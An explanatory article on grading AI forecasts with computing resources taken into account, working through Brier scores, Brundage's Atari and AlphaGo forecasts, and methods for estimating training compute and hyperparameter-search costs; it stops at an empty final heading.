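# Judging AI forecasts with computing resources taken into account

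## Why the compute behind a result matters when a forecast is graded

Compute-normalised evaluation grades forecasts and trend claims about artificial intelligence (AI) in a way that accounts for the computing power behind each result. This can change the grade. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Miles Brundage (2018) marked as true his predictions of how well AI systems would play Atari video games by the end of 2017. Marc Bellemare, the researcher he had asked to check them, replied that they had not come true if one compared systems at equal computing power.

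AI systems have become more expensive to build as they have improved. If much of the rise in their test scores came from larger budgets, someone who attributes it to better ideas will be wrong about the cause, and may also wrongly predict what happens once budgets stop growing.

### Compute, forecasts and scores

Compute is the arithmetic a computer does to train or run an AI system. Researchers usually count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is used to produce a model, while inference compute is used each time the finished model runs, whether it answers one question or works for hours on a piece of software.

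Some laws count only training compute, such as the EU AI Act, which has a threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) warns that policymakers who leave out inference compute risk underestimating what a model can do, since developers can improve performance with either kind. Inference compute matters for test results too. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, treats a score on a benchmark (a standard test) as the joint product of the model, the version of the test, the prompting set-up, the inference budget and the scoring procedure. A larger inference budget may therefore raise the same model's score.

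A forecast gives the probability that a described event will happen by some date. It is resolved when someone decides, under stated rules, whether the event happened. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) write that a forecasting target usually has to be well specified and possible to evaluate unambiguously to be valuable. Few AI forecasts have been resolved. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count this lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

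Once a set of forecasts has resolved, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the modern form for yes-or-no events:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(f_t - o_t)^2$$

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *f<sub>t</sub>* is the probability the forecaster gave to event *t*, and *o<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If a forecaster gives 80% to one event and 70% to another, and only the first happens, the squared gaps are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, so the score is their mean, 0.265. If a stricter grader also resolves the first forecast as false because the result took too much compute, its squared gap becomes 0.64 and the score more than doubles, to 0.565, even though the forecaster's probabilities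 are the same.

The formula comes from weather forecasting. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) summed the squared gaps over every possible outcome, both rain and no rain, so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones for a yes-or-no event. Brier wanted a score that gives forecasters no reason to state anything except their honest probability. Rain gauges showed whether to record a one or a zero, but in AI forecasting someone has to decide what counts, and compute is one of the things graders can disagree about.

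Many current forecasts concern the time horizon of AI agents, which is the length of task an agent can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the research organisation METR measures it. METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records their times. It runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon often finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would, because the horizon measures the task's difficulty, not the agent's speed. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It also caps the time and the tokens (the fragments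 of text that a model reads and writes) for each run, so every time horizon is measured under a limit on inference compute.

### Where a better result comes from

A higher score than last year's can come from better methods, cheaper hardware or more spending. Improvement in methods is called algorithmic progress, which means getting the same performance from less compute, or better performance from the same compute. Cheaper hardware lets a laboratory buy more FLOP with the same money. A laboratory can also buy more FLOP by spending more, even if neither methods nor chips have changed.

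Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI inputs, reports in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, and the cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. The periods differ, but the numbers fit together well, since 1.49 times 3.5 is about 5.2. On a logarithmic scale, where yearly growth factors add up, higher spending accounts for roughly three-quarters of the growth in training compute.

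Better methods add to this, but nobody knows by how much with any great confidence. Epoch AI's newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The interval is so wide because developers often don't publish their training compute and benchmarks soon stop being informative. The post also argues that better training data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress.

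Researchers' impressions are weak evidence of how much each input contributed to AI progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) asked researchers how much less progress the field would have made over the past decade if each of five inputs had been half as large. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have reduced progress most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have reduced it least. But the estimates for the five inputs were fairly close, and so many people answered exactly 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misread the question.

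### Several states of the art

*Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage 2015), a workshop paper that appeared in print in 2016, gives the clearest early account of how compute affects the measurement of AI progress. Brundage complained that people arguing about automation or runaway machine intelligence relied on theories of AI progress too vague to test. Part of the vagueness lay in the phrase "state of the art". In machine vision, he pointed out, one can measure how well an algorithm performs on an average consumer's computer or on the largest computer cluster in the world. The cluster will give the higher number, but the home computer is more relevant for some purposes.

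Hardware is only one of the conditions behind a result. A system may do well in a field with plentiful training data and badly in one without. Human effort also matters. A result that requires a graduate student to tune the system for each new task represents less progress, other things being equal, than the same result that a non-expert could get. Brundage therefore proposed speaking of "states of the art" and stating the conditions behind each, with numbers where possible. A forecast such as "the best score will exceed 80" is incomplete until it is clear which state of the art it refers to. His own Atari forecasts, a little over a year later, set no limit on hardware.

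The paper also explains why the effects of methods and hardware are hard to separate. Faster chips raise the performance of an existing algorithm by letting researchers train larger networks on more data. New software can make larger amounts of hardware usable, as happened when engineers learned to spread training over many machines. Either faster chips or new software can make a system faster at the same level of skill. Cheap computing also speeds up the search for better algorithms, since researchers can run more experiments. A grader who removes the direct effect of compute from a result will therefore still credit to methods some ideas that only a rich laboratory could have afforded to find.

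*Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (Martínez-Plumed, Avin, Brundage and colleagues, 2018) plots AI systems by their performance and by the resources they use, including data, expert knowledge, human labour, computation and time. A system lies on the Pareto surface if no other system beats it on one dimension without doing worse on another. A new system counts as progress if it pushes this surface outward anywhere that some user cares about. A record score at enormous expense does that, and so does last year's score on a cheap machine. A slice through the surface at one level of spending gives the state of the art at that budget, which is the best result anyone has achieved within the limit.

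### Three questions inside one forecast

Suppose someone predicts that the best score on a benchmark will pass 80 by December. In December a laboratory reports 82, having spent twenty times as much compute as last year's leader. The best system within last year's budget scores 65. (The numbers are invented.) Three questions were hiding in the prediction:

- What will the best system do, at any cost? It scored 82.
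- What will a fixed budget buy? A score of 65.
- How much will anyone spend? Twenty times as much as before.

Whether AI achieves a given result by a given date depends on how much methods improve and how much compute is used. A forecaster can predict the result correctly while misjudging both, for example by expecting major new methods and flat compute budgets when methods actually improved little and budgets grew.

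A fixed compute budget needs a unit. Results under a dollar limit include the gains from cheaper chips, while results under a FLOP limit exclude them. If computation per dollar grows at Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year, the same number of dollars buys about 3.3 times as much computation after three years, so a dollar limit soon allows much more computation than a FLOP limit that was initially equivalent. Limiting only training compute also leaves inference compute unlimited, and vice versa.

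*From AGI to ASI* (2026) separates the question of how much compute will be available from the question of how that compute will translate into capability. It finds the first question easier to answer, because the compute behind the largest training runs has grown steadily for a decade, at about fourfold a year. The evidence on the second comes mostly from today's benchmarks.

Which forecast matters depends on who is using it. Someone watching for dangerous capabilities, such as help with building a biological weapon, first needs to know when any developer could reach them at any cost, since the danger begins when one well-funded developer does. They then need to know when a developer could do so on a fixed budget. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models how capabilities spread among actors with different budgets. In the model,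 better efficiency lets the largest investor reach a capability first. Further gains bring it within reach of an actor with a moderate budget, but by then the largest investor has reached a stronger one. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues similarly argue that malicious users become a concern when a powerful capability needs very few resources. A forecast of only the first date doesn't show how long governments have to prepare before the second.

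Knowing whether AI can do a task at any cost is of little use for predicting automation, because an employer compares the price of running a system with the price of a worker. The relevant figure is the cost ratio, the first price divided by the second. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues complained in 2018 that studies of automation rarely made clear whether they meant automation at a reasonable cost or at any cost, though the estimated probability for a given task might change completely between the two. Brundage adds that reliability matters as well as price, since a system that almost always beats people but fails catastrophically in the remaining cases may be a poor choice for a company that fears lawsuits. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten a year, so a task that is too expensive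 to automate today may soon become affordable.

For someone studying research progress, compute is a confounder, a second cause mixed in with the one of interest. They want the answer for a fixed budget, preferably measured in FLOP so that falling chip prices don't affect it either. Future spending matters most to people who can influence it. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking conditional questions, such as how a projected timeline changes under different levels of investment, because an official can't learn from a probability alone what a decision would change.

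### The case for grading on the outcome alone

One reasonable view is that compute should not affect how a forecast is graded. The forecaster gave a probability to an event, the event happened, and the forecast never specified how much compute it would take. A forecaster who foresaw that companies would spend twenty times more was also right about something important and deserves credit for it. Capabilities can have consequences even while they are expensive. Brundage quotes Bellemare as granting that there is a case for making methods work on large distributed systems, which takes skill as well as money.

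A grader who applies a budget that the question didn't mention can penalise an honest forecast, which is the kind of distortion Brier designed his score to avoid. A forecaster might see an 80% chance that some laboratory will reach a given score, but only a 30% chance that anyone will do so within last year's budget. The question mentions no budget, so she answers 80%. If the grader then applies last year's budget, her expected Brier score is 0.46, worse than the 0.21 she would have expected from answering 30%.

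Accounting for compute is also difficult in practice, because anyone can look up a benchmark score but the compute behind it is often secret. Of the 62 systems in Costa's sample, 27 are closed, meaning that their developers keep the model's weights to themselves. Public estimates of training compute are missing for 19 of those 27, including every closed release from 2026.

A forecast that set no limit on compute should be resolved on what happened. A grader who adds a limit afterwards is grading a different forecast. But compute still matters, because people use resolved forecasts as evidence of how fast methods are improving and what next year will bring, and they can't tell from "true" alone whether ideas or money produced the result. A separate grade at equal compute gives them part of the answer. Brundage did something similar in 2018 when he left his Atari forecasts as true but warned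 that, without a caveat about compute, they could make progress look greater than it had been.

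## Atari and Go: the same results graded with and without a compute limit

In January 2017 Brundage gave probabilities for about a dozen developments in AI, most due by the end of the year. A year later he graded the forecasts publicly. Three of them concerned scores on Atari video games. These three are a good test of compute-normalised evaluation because he published every probability and the developers of the leading systems described the hardware they had used.

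An Atari agent is a program that sees the game screen and learns by trial and error to score more points, a method known as reinforcement learning. Points in one game mean nothing in another, so researchers convert each score to a human scale:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random play}}{\text{human} - \text{random play}}$$

Atari scores are normalised so that random button-pressing gets 0% and a professional game tester gets 100%. In Alien, according to *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024), random play earns 227 points and the tester earns 7,127, so an agent with 3,610 points has a normalised score of 49%. The usual summary is the median over 57 games, because a few games with very high normalised scores dominate the mean.

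Brundage made his forecasts by extending the trend on a graph by eye. The best median score in 2016 was about 150%. He gave an 80% chance that it would be between 300% and 500% at the end of 2017, and a 60% chance that it would be between 400% and 500%. The best mean score was 877%, and he gave a 60% chance that it would be between 1500% and 4000% by then. The score had to come from one algorithm with the same settings in every game, though the algorithm could train on each game separately.

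### How Ape-X reached 434%

Both median forecasts came true when Ape-X, a system from the AI laboratory DeepMind, scored 434%. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) describes its training. For each game, 360 copies of the agent played at once, each on its own processor core, and sent their experiences to a shared memory. A single learner with a graphics processor (GPU) updated the network, using mainly the experiences whose results differed most from the network's predictions. The copies fetched the updated network about every three seconds.

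DeepMind had published another agent, Rainbow, in October 2017 (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017). It combined six known improvements to DQN, an older algorithm, and reached a median of 223% on one GPU. Brundage knew of no higher median achieved with computing resources comparable to those used in 2016 papers.

| Per game | Rainbow | Ape-X |
|---|---|---|
| Median score | 223% | 434% |
| Frames of play | 200 million | 22,800 million |
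| Hardware | 1 GPU | 376 processor cores and 1 GPU |
| Training time | 10 days | 5 days |

How much more compute Ape-X used than Rainbow depends on the measure. Ape-X used 114 times as many frames. In 2017 Brundage compared Atari agents by counting a GPU as five ordinary processors (CPUs). By that rule, Ape-X used 38 times as much processor time if each core counts as one CPU. The difference was smaller for the learner, which processed roughly ten times as many remembered steps as Rainbow's, based on the published settings. These ratios don't count FLOP, but all of them are far from equal compute.

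Much of Ape-X's advantage came from the extra play. Horgan and colleagues trained it on six games with between 8 and 256 players, while the learner updated the network at the same rate. Scores rose consistently with the number of players. To test whether this was only because more players kept the memory fresher, they ran 32 players and entered each experience eight times. The memory was then as fresh as with 256 players but less varied, and the agent did worse. Ape-X also lacked two of Rainbow's six improvements, so a more advanced learning rule does not explain why it won.

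Bellemare saw significant progress on each measure but objected that all three forecasts fail at equal compute. He wrote that comparing Ape-X with earlier agents was "more measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers" than measuring the technology. The results also lend some support to his case for work on large distributed systems. Gorila, an earlier distributed system, used more than 100 CPUs and reached a median of only 96%, so extra processors were not enough by themselves.

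About a quarter of the year's progress remains under a compute limit. The best median score was about 150% in 2016, and it rose by 284 points without a limit and by 73 points on one GPU.

### Two more conditions, and a weaker case

Brundage's 2017 forecast specified neither a compute limit nor how the games should start. Ape-X's median of 434% comes from games that begin with a random number of idle moves. When Horgan and colleagues started the games from positions in human play, which is a harder test, the median was 358%, so on that test the 400–500% forecast is false even without a compute limit. Brundage had specified idle starts in a 2016 forecast.

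An agent called UNREAL had a median of 331% with 16 cores and 250 million frames, which would satisfy the 300–500% forecast on modest hardware. Brundage excluded it because its developers had tuned its settings separately for each game. Such tuning also takes compute, since developers must train the agent repeatedly to find the best settings.

The case for marking the mean-score forecast false is weaker. Brundage's example of a mean above 1500% came from *Noisy Networks for Exploration* (Fortunato, Azar and colleagues, 2017), which added learned random noise to an agent's network so that it would try more varied actions. The paper reports that the noise adds little computation. According to Brundage, the high scores took 300 million frames, which is 1.5 to 3 times the typical 100 or 200 million, compared with 114 times for Ape-X. Bellemare's "no" covered this forecast too, but a grader who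 allowed a little slack in the compute budget might disagree with him.

### The Brier score under each grading

Brundage calculated a Brier score of 0.22, a little better than the 0.25 he would have got by always forecasting 50%. The squared gaps between his twelve forecasts and the outcomes add up to 2.6825. Marking the three Atari forecasts false raises the squared gap from 0.04 to 0.64 for the 80% forecast and from 0.16 to 0.36 for each 60% forecast. This raises the total by 1 to 3.6825, and dividing by 12 gives a Brier score of 0.31.

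His sum also mistakenly includes a 60% forecast he had decided not to count, about which techniques would help with transfer learning (reusing skills from one task in another). The table gives the scores with and without this forecast.

| Grading | Twelve forecasts | Eleven forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Both median forecasts false | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| All three Atari forecasts false | 0.31 | 0.30 |

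With the limit, Brundage's forecasts therefore go from scoring slightly better than 50% guesses to scoring clearly worse, even if the mean forecast still counts as true. He had noticed that all his errors overestimated progress. The limit raises his errors from four to seven out of eleven forecasts, and the three new ones also overestimate progress.

The sample is small, and the two median forecasts are not independent, because any score that falls in the narrower range also falls in the wider one. The figure of 0.31 shows how badly a reader would have done by treating Brundage's probabilities as forecasts about methods alone. It does not measure his skill, since his forecasts set no compute limit.

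### A forecast with a limit on data

Brundage made another Atari forecast that did include a limit. He gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2017 some agent would match the score of A3C, an algorithm from 2016, with 5% as much data. UNREAL already learned about ten times faster than A3C, and he expected that speed to double. The limit applied to frames, so an agent could do more computing per frame and still qualify. But it could not qualify by playing far more, as Ape-X had done to meet the other forecasts.

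He and Bellemare both resolved this forecast as true because of Rainbow, but they could not find how much data A3C had used, which they needed to calculate 5% of it. Horgan and colleagues' comparison of agents leaves that entry blank.

| Frames assumed for A3C | 5% of that | Had Rainbow matched A3C by then? |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million (Brundage) | 10 million | Yes, from Brundage's reading of a graph |
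| 320 million (Bellemare at first) | 16 million | Not quite, from Bellemare's reading |
| 1 billion (Bellemare later) | 50 million | Yes; Rainbow had passed every older agent in the comparison by 44 million |

The 200 million frames were the length of Rainbow's training run, not A3C's. Brundage's reading of the graph is also doubtful, because *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) estimates that Rainbow's median after 10 million frames was about 70%, below A3C's published median of 116%. Bellemare reached his figure of 1 billion frames by comparing a learning curve in one paper with a score in another. It would require each of A3C's 16 cores to process about 180 frames a second for four days, a rate he found plausible. However, Fortunato and colleagues trained their own A3C agents on 320 million frames, the number Bellemare had first assumed.

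The forecast is probably true, but its grade depends on how many frames A3C used, which nobody had reported. If A3C used 320 million frames and the forecast was false, Brundage's published score rises from 0.22 to 0.26, which is worse than always forecasting 50%.

Later work showed that such efficiency was possible. The agent in *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* reached a median of 205.7% after 10 million frames, which took about seven and a half hours on one GPU. The original Rainbow needed 200 million frames to reach 231% on the same 53 games. By 2024, the desktop-PC agent in *Beyond The Rainbow* scored 18,999 on Alien, or 272% on the human scale, compared with 49% for the version of Rainbow it was tested against, both after 200 million frames. These comparisons are rough even with equal data, because the quality of the code can matter as much as a new idea. Another implementation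 of Rainbow reached only 145.8% after 200 million frames.

A 2016 survey of AI researchers avoided the dispute about compute by counting a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year. Respondents forecast when AI would outperform professional testers at every Atari game. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, thought that Agent57, from DeepMind, a rich laboratory, had probably reached this milestone by beating the human baseline in all 57 games.

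### AlphaGo on one GPU and on 280

Brundage had already tried to adjust the performance of DeepMind's AlphaGo for hardware in 2016. AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European Go champion, by five games to none in October 2015 and was about to play Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. It used one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning, and both guided a search through possible continuations. More hardware let it search further in the same time, so the compute that varied was inference compute, whereas in the Atari case it was training compute.

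DeepMind tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, always with two seconds per move. Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, drew attention to how much the results varied. The smallest version ran on 48 CPUs and one GPU and had an Elo rating of about 2200, which is amateur strength. Hardware alone raised the same program to professional strength, with the largest version using 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs and rating well over 3000. A player who is 800 Elo points ahead should win about 99% of games.

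The older program Crazy Stone used no GPUs and slightly fewer CPUs than the smallest AlphaGo. Brundage found no rival program with more than about 36 CPUs, though one from Facebook used up to 64 GPUs. DeepMind's chart of AlphaGo's lead over other programs showed a version with eight GPUs. Brundage estimated that with one GPU, AlphaGo would have been only slightly ahead of Crazy Stone and another leading program, Zen. In the terms of his earlier paper, comparing AlphaGo on its full cluster with Crazy Stone meant comparing two different states of the art.

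He wanted to adjust for data and effort as well. AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of games played on an internet Go server, and 15 to 20 people had worked on it, compared with one or two on Facebook's program. He concluded that people should be at least slightly less surprised by the result.

### Yamashita's extrapolation and the Lee Sedol match

Some people, including Crazy Stone's author Rémi Coulom, had predicted that computers would need another decade or so to beat the best human players. Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go programs' strength as of 2011 and predicted that they would overtake the best humans in four years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, so Yamashita was off by about a year.

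Yamashita's forecast looks somewhat worse with a hardware limit. The trend he extended came from small teams with small machines, and Brundage notes that it had slowed in the years before AlphaGo. According to the University of Alberta's *computer go* page, top professionals could beat the best programs before AlphaGo even after giving them a three-stone head start. In 2017, a version of AlphaGo running on a single machine beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. If the limit is one machine, Yamashita was about two years off, although that machine used specialised chips that didn't exist when he made the forecast. Coulom was too pessimistic with or without the limit.

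The day before the Lee Sedol match began, Brundage made his own projection by plotting AlphaGo's Elo rating against its number of GPUs and extending the trend, treating extra thinking time as equivalent to extra hardware. The match would allow about five minutes per move, 150 times as long as in DeepMind's tests. Even without any improvement to the program, the projected rating was about 3500, roughly Lee Sedol's level.

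The projection assumed that extra hardware would help a strong player as much as a weak one, which Brundage admitted might be wrong. Later evidence partly supports the assumption. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), which rebuilt one of AlphaGo's successors, found that doubling the search still added about 200 Elo points to a superhuman program. But AlphaGo was a different program, so its gain per doubling may differ.

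AlphaGo's victory could not confirm the projection, because DeepMind had changed the program in the meantime. According to Andy Okun, David Silver of DeepMind said at a 2017 summit in China that the version that played Lee Sedol could give the Fan Hui version a three-stone head start. The hardware had also changed, from 176 GPUs for the Fan Hui version to 48 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, for the Lee Sedol version (DeepMind, 2017). The win fits Brundage's projection, but AlphaGo could also have won because of the new program, even if longer thinking had helped little. A defeat would have been more informative, since AlphaGo would have lost despite the improvements. To test the projection properly, DeepMind would have had to enter the old program in the match with more thinking time. Brundage wrote only that AlphaGo had "a very good chance", so his forecast cannot be given a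 Brier score either.

### The case that AlphaGo was still a jump

AlphaGo was far ahead of other Go programs even without the cluster. On a single machine, it lost only one of about 500 games against programs including Crazy Stone and Zen. The cluster version won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, a lead of about 210 Elo points. A record of 499 wins and one loss corresponds to a lead of more than 1,000 points. That estimate is imprecise because it depends on a single loss, but the single-machine version's lead over its rivals was clearly much larger than the cluster version's lead over it.

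Brundage would reply that this machine probably had eight GPUs, and that with one GPU most of the lead disappears. But GPUs alone can't explain the lead. Facebook's program, which lacked AlphaGo's methods, used as many as 64 GPUs, though with only eight CPUs, and it was weaker than Zen at its best.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) also reports that AlphaGo's networks, without any search, played about as well as the best earlier programs did with search. AlphaGo was therefore competitive even with very little inference compute. This comparison doesn't adjust for training compute, however, and the networks took a great deal of computation to train.

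Later versions of AlphaGo needed far less hardware to play. Silver said the version that beat Ke Jie used a tenth of the computation of the version that beat Lee Sedol. DeepMind lists four TPUs for AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games and beat the Lee Sedol version 100–0 after three days of training. *truth from zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero's rating at 5185, more than 1,500 points above the best human. Brundage had questioned in 2016 whether strong play depended on the collection of human games, and AlphaGo Zero showed that it did not. These comparisons again leave out the compute used in training. For the compute used in play, the evidence favours a real jump in methods on a single well-equipped machine. The jump looks larger on the cluster and almost vanishes on one GPU.

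## Counting the compute behind a result

The comparison of Ape-X with Rainbow used frames and processor time instead of FLOP. For language models, researchers usually estimate the FLOP directly, either from the arithmetic the training required or from how much the chips could have done in the time they ran.

### Two estimates of training compute

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In a dense transformer, a common design for language models, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Each one contributes roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model reads a token, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains the methods behind its database of AI models, therefore gives this rule:

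$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

Tokens count again each time the model trains on them. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which matches the figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, the rule should count only the parameters used. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, counting them all overstates its compute by a factor of 15. The rule also omits part of the compute for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others. This part grows with the length of the text. By Epoch AI's more detailed formulas, it increases Llama's compute by up to 8% when the model reads 8,192 tokens at a time.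 Meta also trained the model on stretches of 131,072 tokens, where attention can more than double the compute per token.

The other estimate requires no knowledge of the model's design:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. Chips lose the rest mostly by waiting for memory or for each other. Meta used up to 16,384 H100 GPUs, each sustaining about 400 trillion FLOP per second, or 41% of its peak. At that rate, 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes about 67 days. An outsider who knew the type and number of chips and the 67-day duration would still have to guess the utilisation. Epoch AI considers 30–50% typical for large runs, so the outsider's estimate could fall anywhere between 2.8 and 4.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

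Some inputs to a compute estimate are much harder to guess than others. The developers of the MedBERT model wrote that they had used one GPU for a week but didn't give the number format, which alone could change the estimate fourfold. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training, and nobody outside the laboratories knows by how much. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 5–20% utilisation for reinforcement learning in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix.

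When both estimates are possible, they are often close. In 2018 OpenAI calculated both for several well-known systems, usually assuming 33% utilisation for GPUs. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, counting operations gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days and GPU time gave 0.0058. A petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Among OpenAI's worked examples, the estimates differed most for a system that searched for network designs, at 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recommends that regulators require developers to report both estimates, since a large gap could be a sign of false reporting.

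### Work outside the final run

Both methods usually cover only the run that produced the released model. Denain and Wu compared the cost of such runs with the total three companies spent on compute for research and development.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

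The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, failed ideas and models the companies never released. These are rough shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. Counting all of a company's research toward one model would also be wrong, because much of it will serve later models.

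Published experiments account for little of this. Meta planned Llama 3 with trial runs of at most 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP each, and even a hundred runs of that size would add less than 3% to the compute of the final run. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 by adding up the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. By this count, the transformer took 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, about a millionth of Llama's final run. Half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2.

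Barnett calls his figures lower bounds on the compute used, because papers rarely report failed experiments. The compute needed could have been lower than his figures, since researchers with less might have used it more carefully. A quarter of the innovations used almost no FLOP, but some of these required a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, briefly needed a cluster capable of 50,000 trillion FLOP per second, so counting only its total FLOP would wrongly suggest that anyone could have developed it.

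A model can also benefit from another model's compute. In distillation, developers train a model on the outputs of another, usually larger one. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, less than training on one, because the model's weights aren't updated. If Llama 3.1 405B generated a trillion tokens, that would take 8.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on those tokens would take 4.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, about a seventeenth of the compute used to generate them, even before counting Llama's own training. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from its model Claude. Anthropic's compute contributed to whatever MiniMax learned from them, but doesn't appear in MiniMax's total.

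Compute counts also often omit reinforcement learning done after pretraining, the main training run. The model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, so much of the compute goes to generating answers, and the factor of 6 no longer applies. The Joint Research Centre estimates that post-training made up about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The effect on performance can be much larger than that share suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning techniques let developers cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training performs as well as an earlier one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. Someone who counted only pretraining would see a tenfold saving, even if the experiments behind the new techniques had used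 up much of it.

Which compute to count is partly a matter of convention. Epoch AI includes the pretraining of any base model but records later fine-tuning separately. The European Commission (2025) addresses the question in an annex to its AI Act guidelines, and the trade news site PPC Land reports that developers must include compute for synthetic data and fine-tuning. The Joint Research Centre warns that any fixed definition will reward designs that move compute outside it. None of these totals includes the inference compute behind a test score, so a grader has to add it separately, at about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token the model reads or writes during the test.

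### The cost of searching for good settings

Developers often train a model many times with different settings and report the best result, as UNREAL's developers did for each Atari game. Anyone who can afford fewer trials should expect a lower best score. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, showed how to estimate that score from trials the developer has already run. Sort the scores of *B* trials from the lowest, *v*<sub>1</sub>, to the highest, *v<sub>B</sub>*. The expected best score from *n* trials is then

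$$\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^n-\left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^n\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the chance that *v<sub>i</sub>* is the highest of *n* scores drawn at random from the list. Suppose method A scored 60, 70, 75 and 80 in four trials, and method B scored 72, 73, 74 and 75. For *n* = 2, the weights are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, so A's expected best score is 75.3 and B's is 74.1.

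| Trials allowed | A | B | A, corrected | B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.3 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 73.5 |
| 2 | 75.3 | 74.1 | 76.7 | 74.3 |
| 4 | 78.1 | 74.6 | 80.0 | 75.0 |

B is the better choice for someone who can run only one trial, and A is better for anyone who can run more. Dodge and colleagues found the same pattern in a real comparison of two text classifiers. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had a higher expected score than a neural network with fewer than 10 trials, but the neural network's was higher with more.

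The corrected columns come from Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*. They proved that the original formula gives estimates that are too low on average, because it can draw the same trial twice. Their version draws *n* different trials, with these weights:

$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\bigg/\binom{B}{n}$$

In one simulation with 25 trials, the original formula on average ranked the worse of two networks first for budgets of 20 to 25 trials.

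In a follow-up, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) found that the correction's estimates varied more from one set of trials to another than the original's. In a test on real results, the correction also picked the worse of two models more often, so they still recommend the original. The choice of formula matters little when there are many more trials than the budget in question. Both formulas assume that developers chose settings at random, so they don't cover tuning by hand, and neither can predict the result of more than *B* trials.

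### FLOP, chip-hours, tokens and dollars

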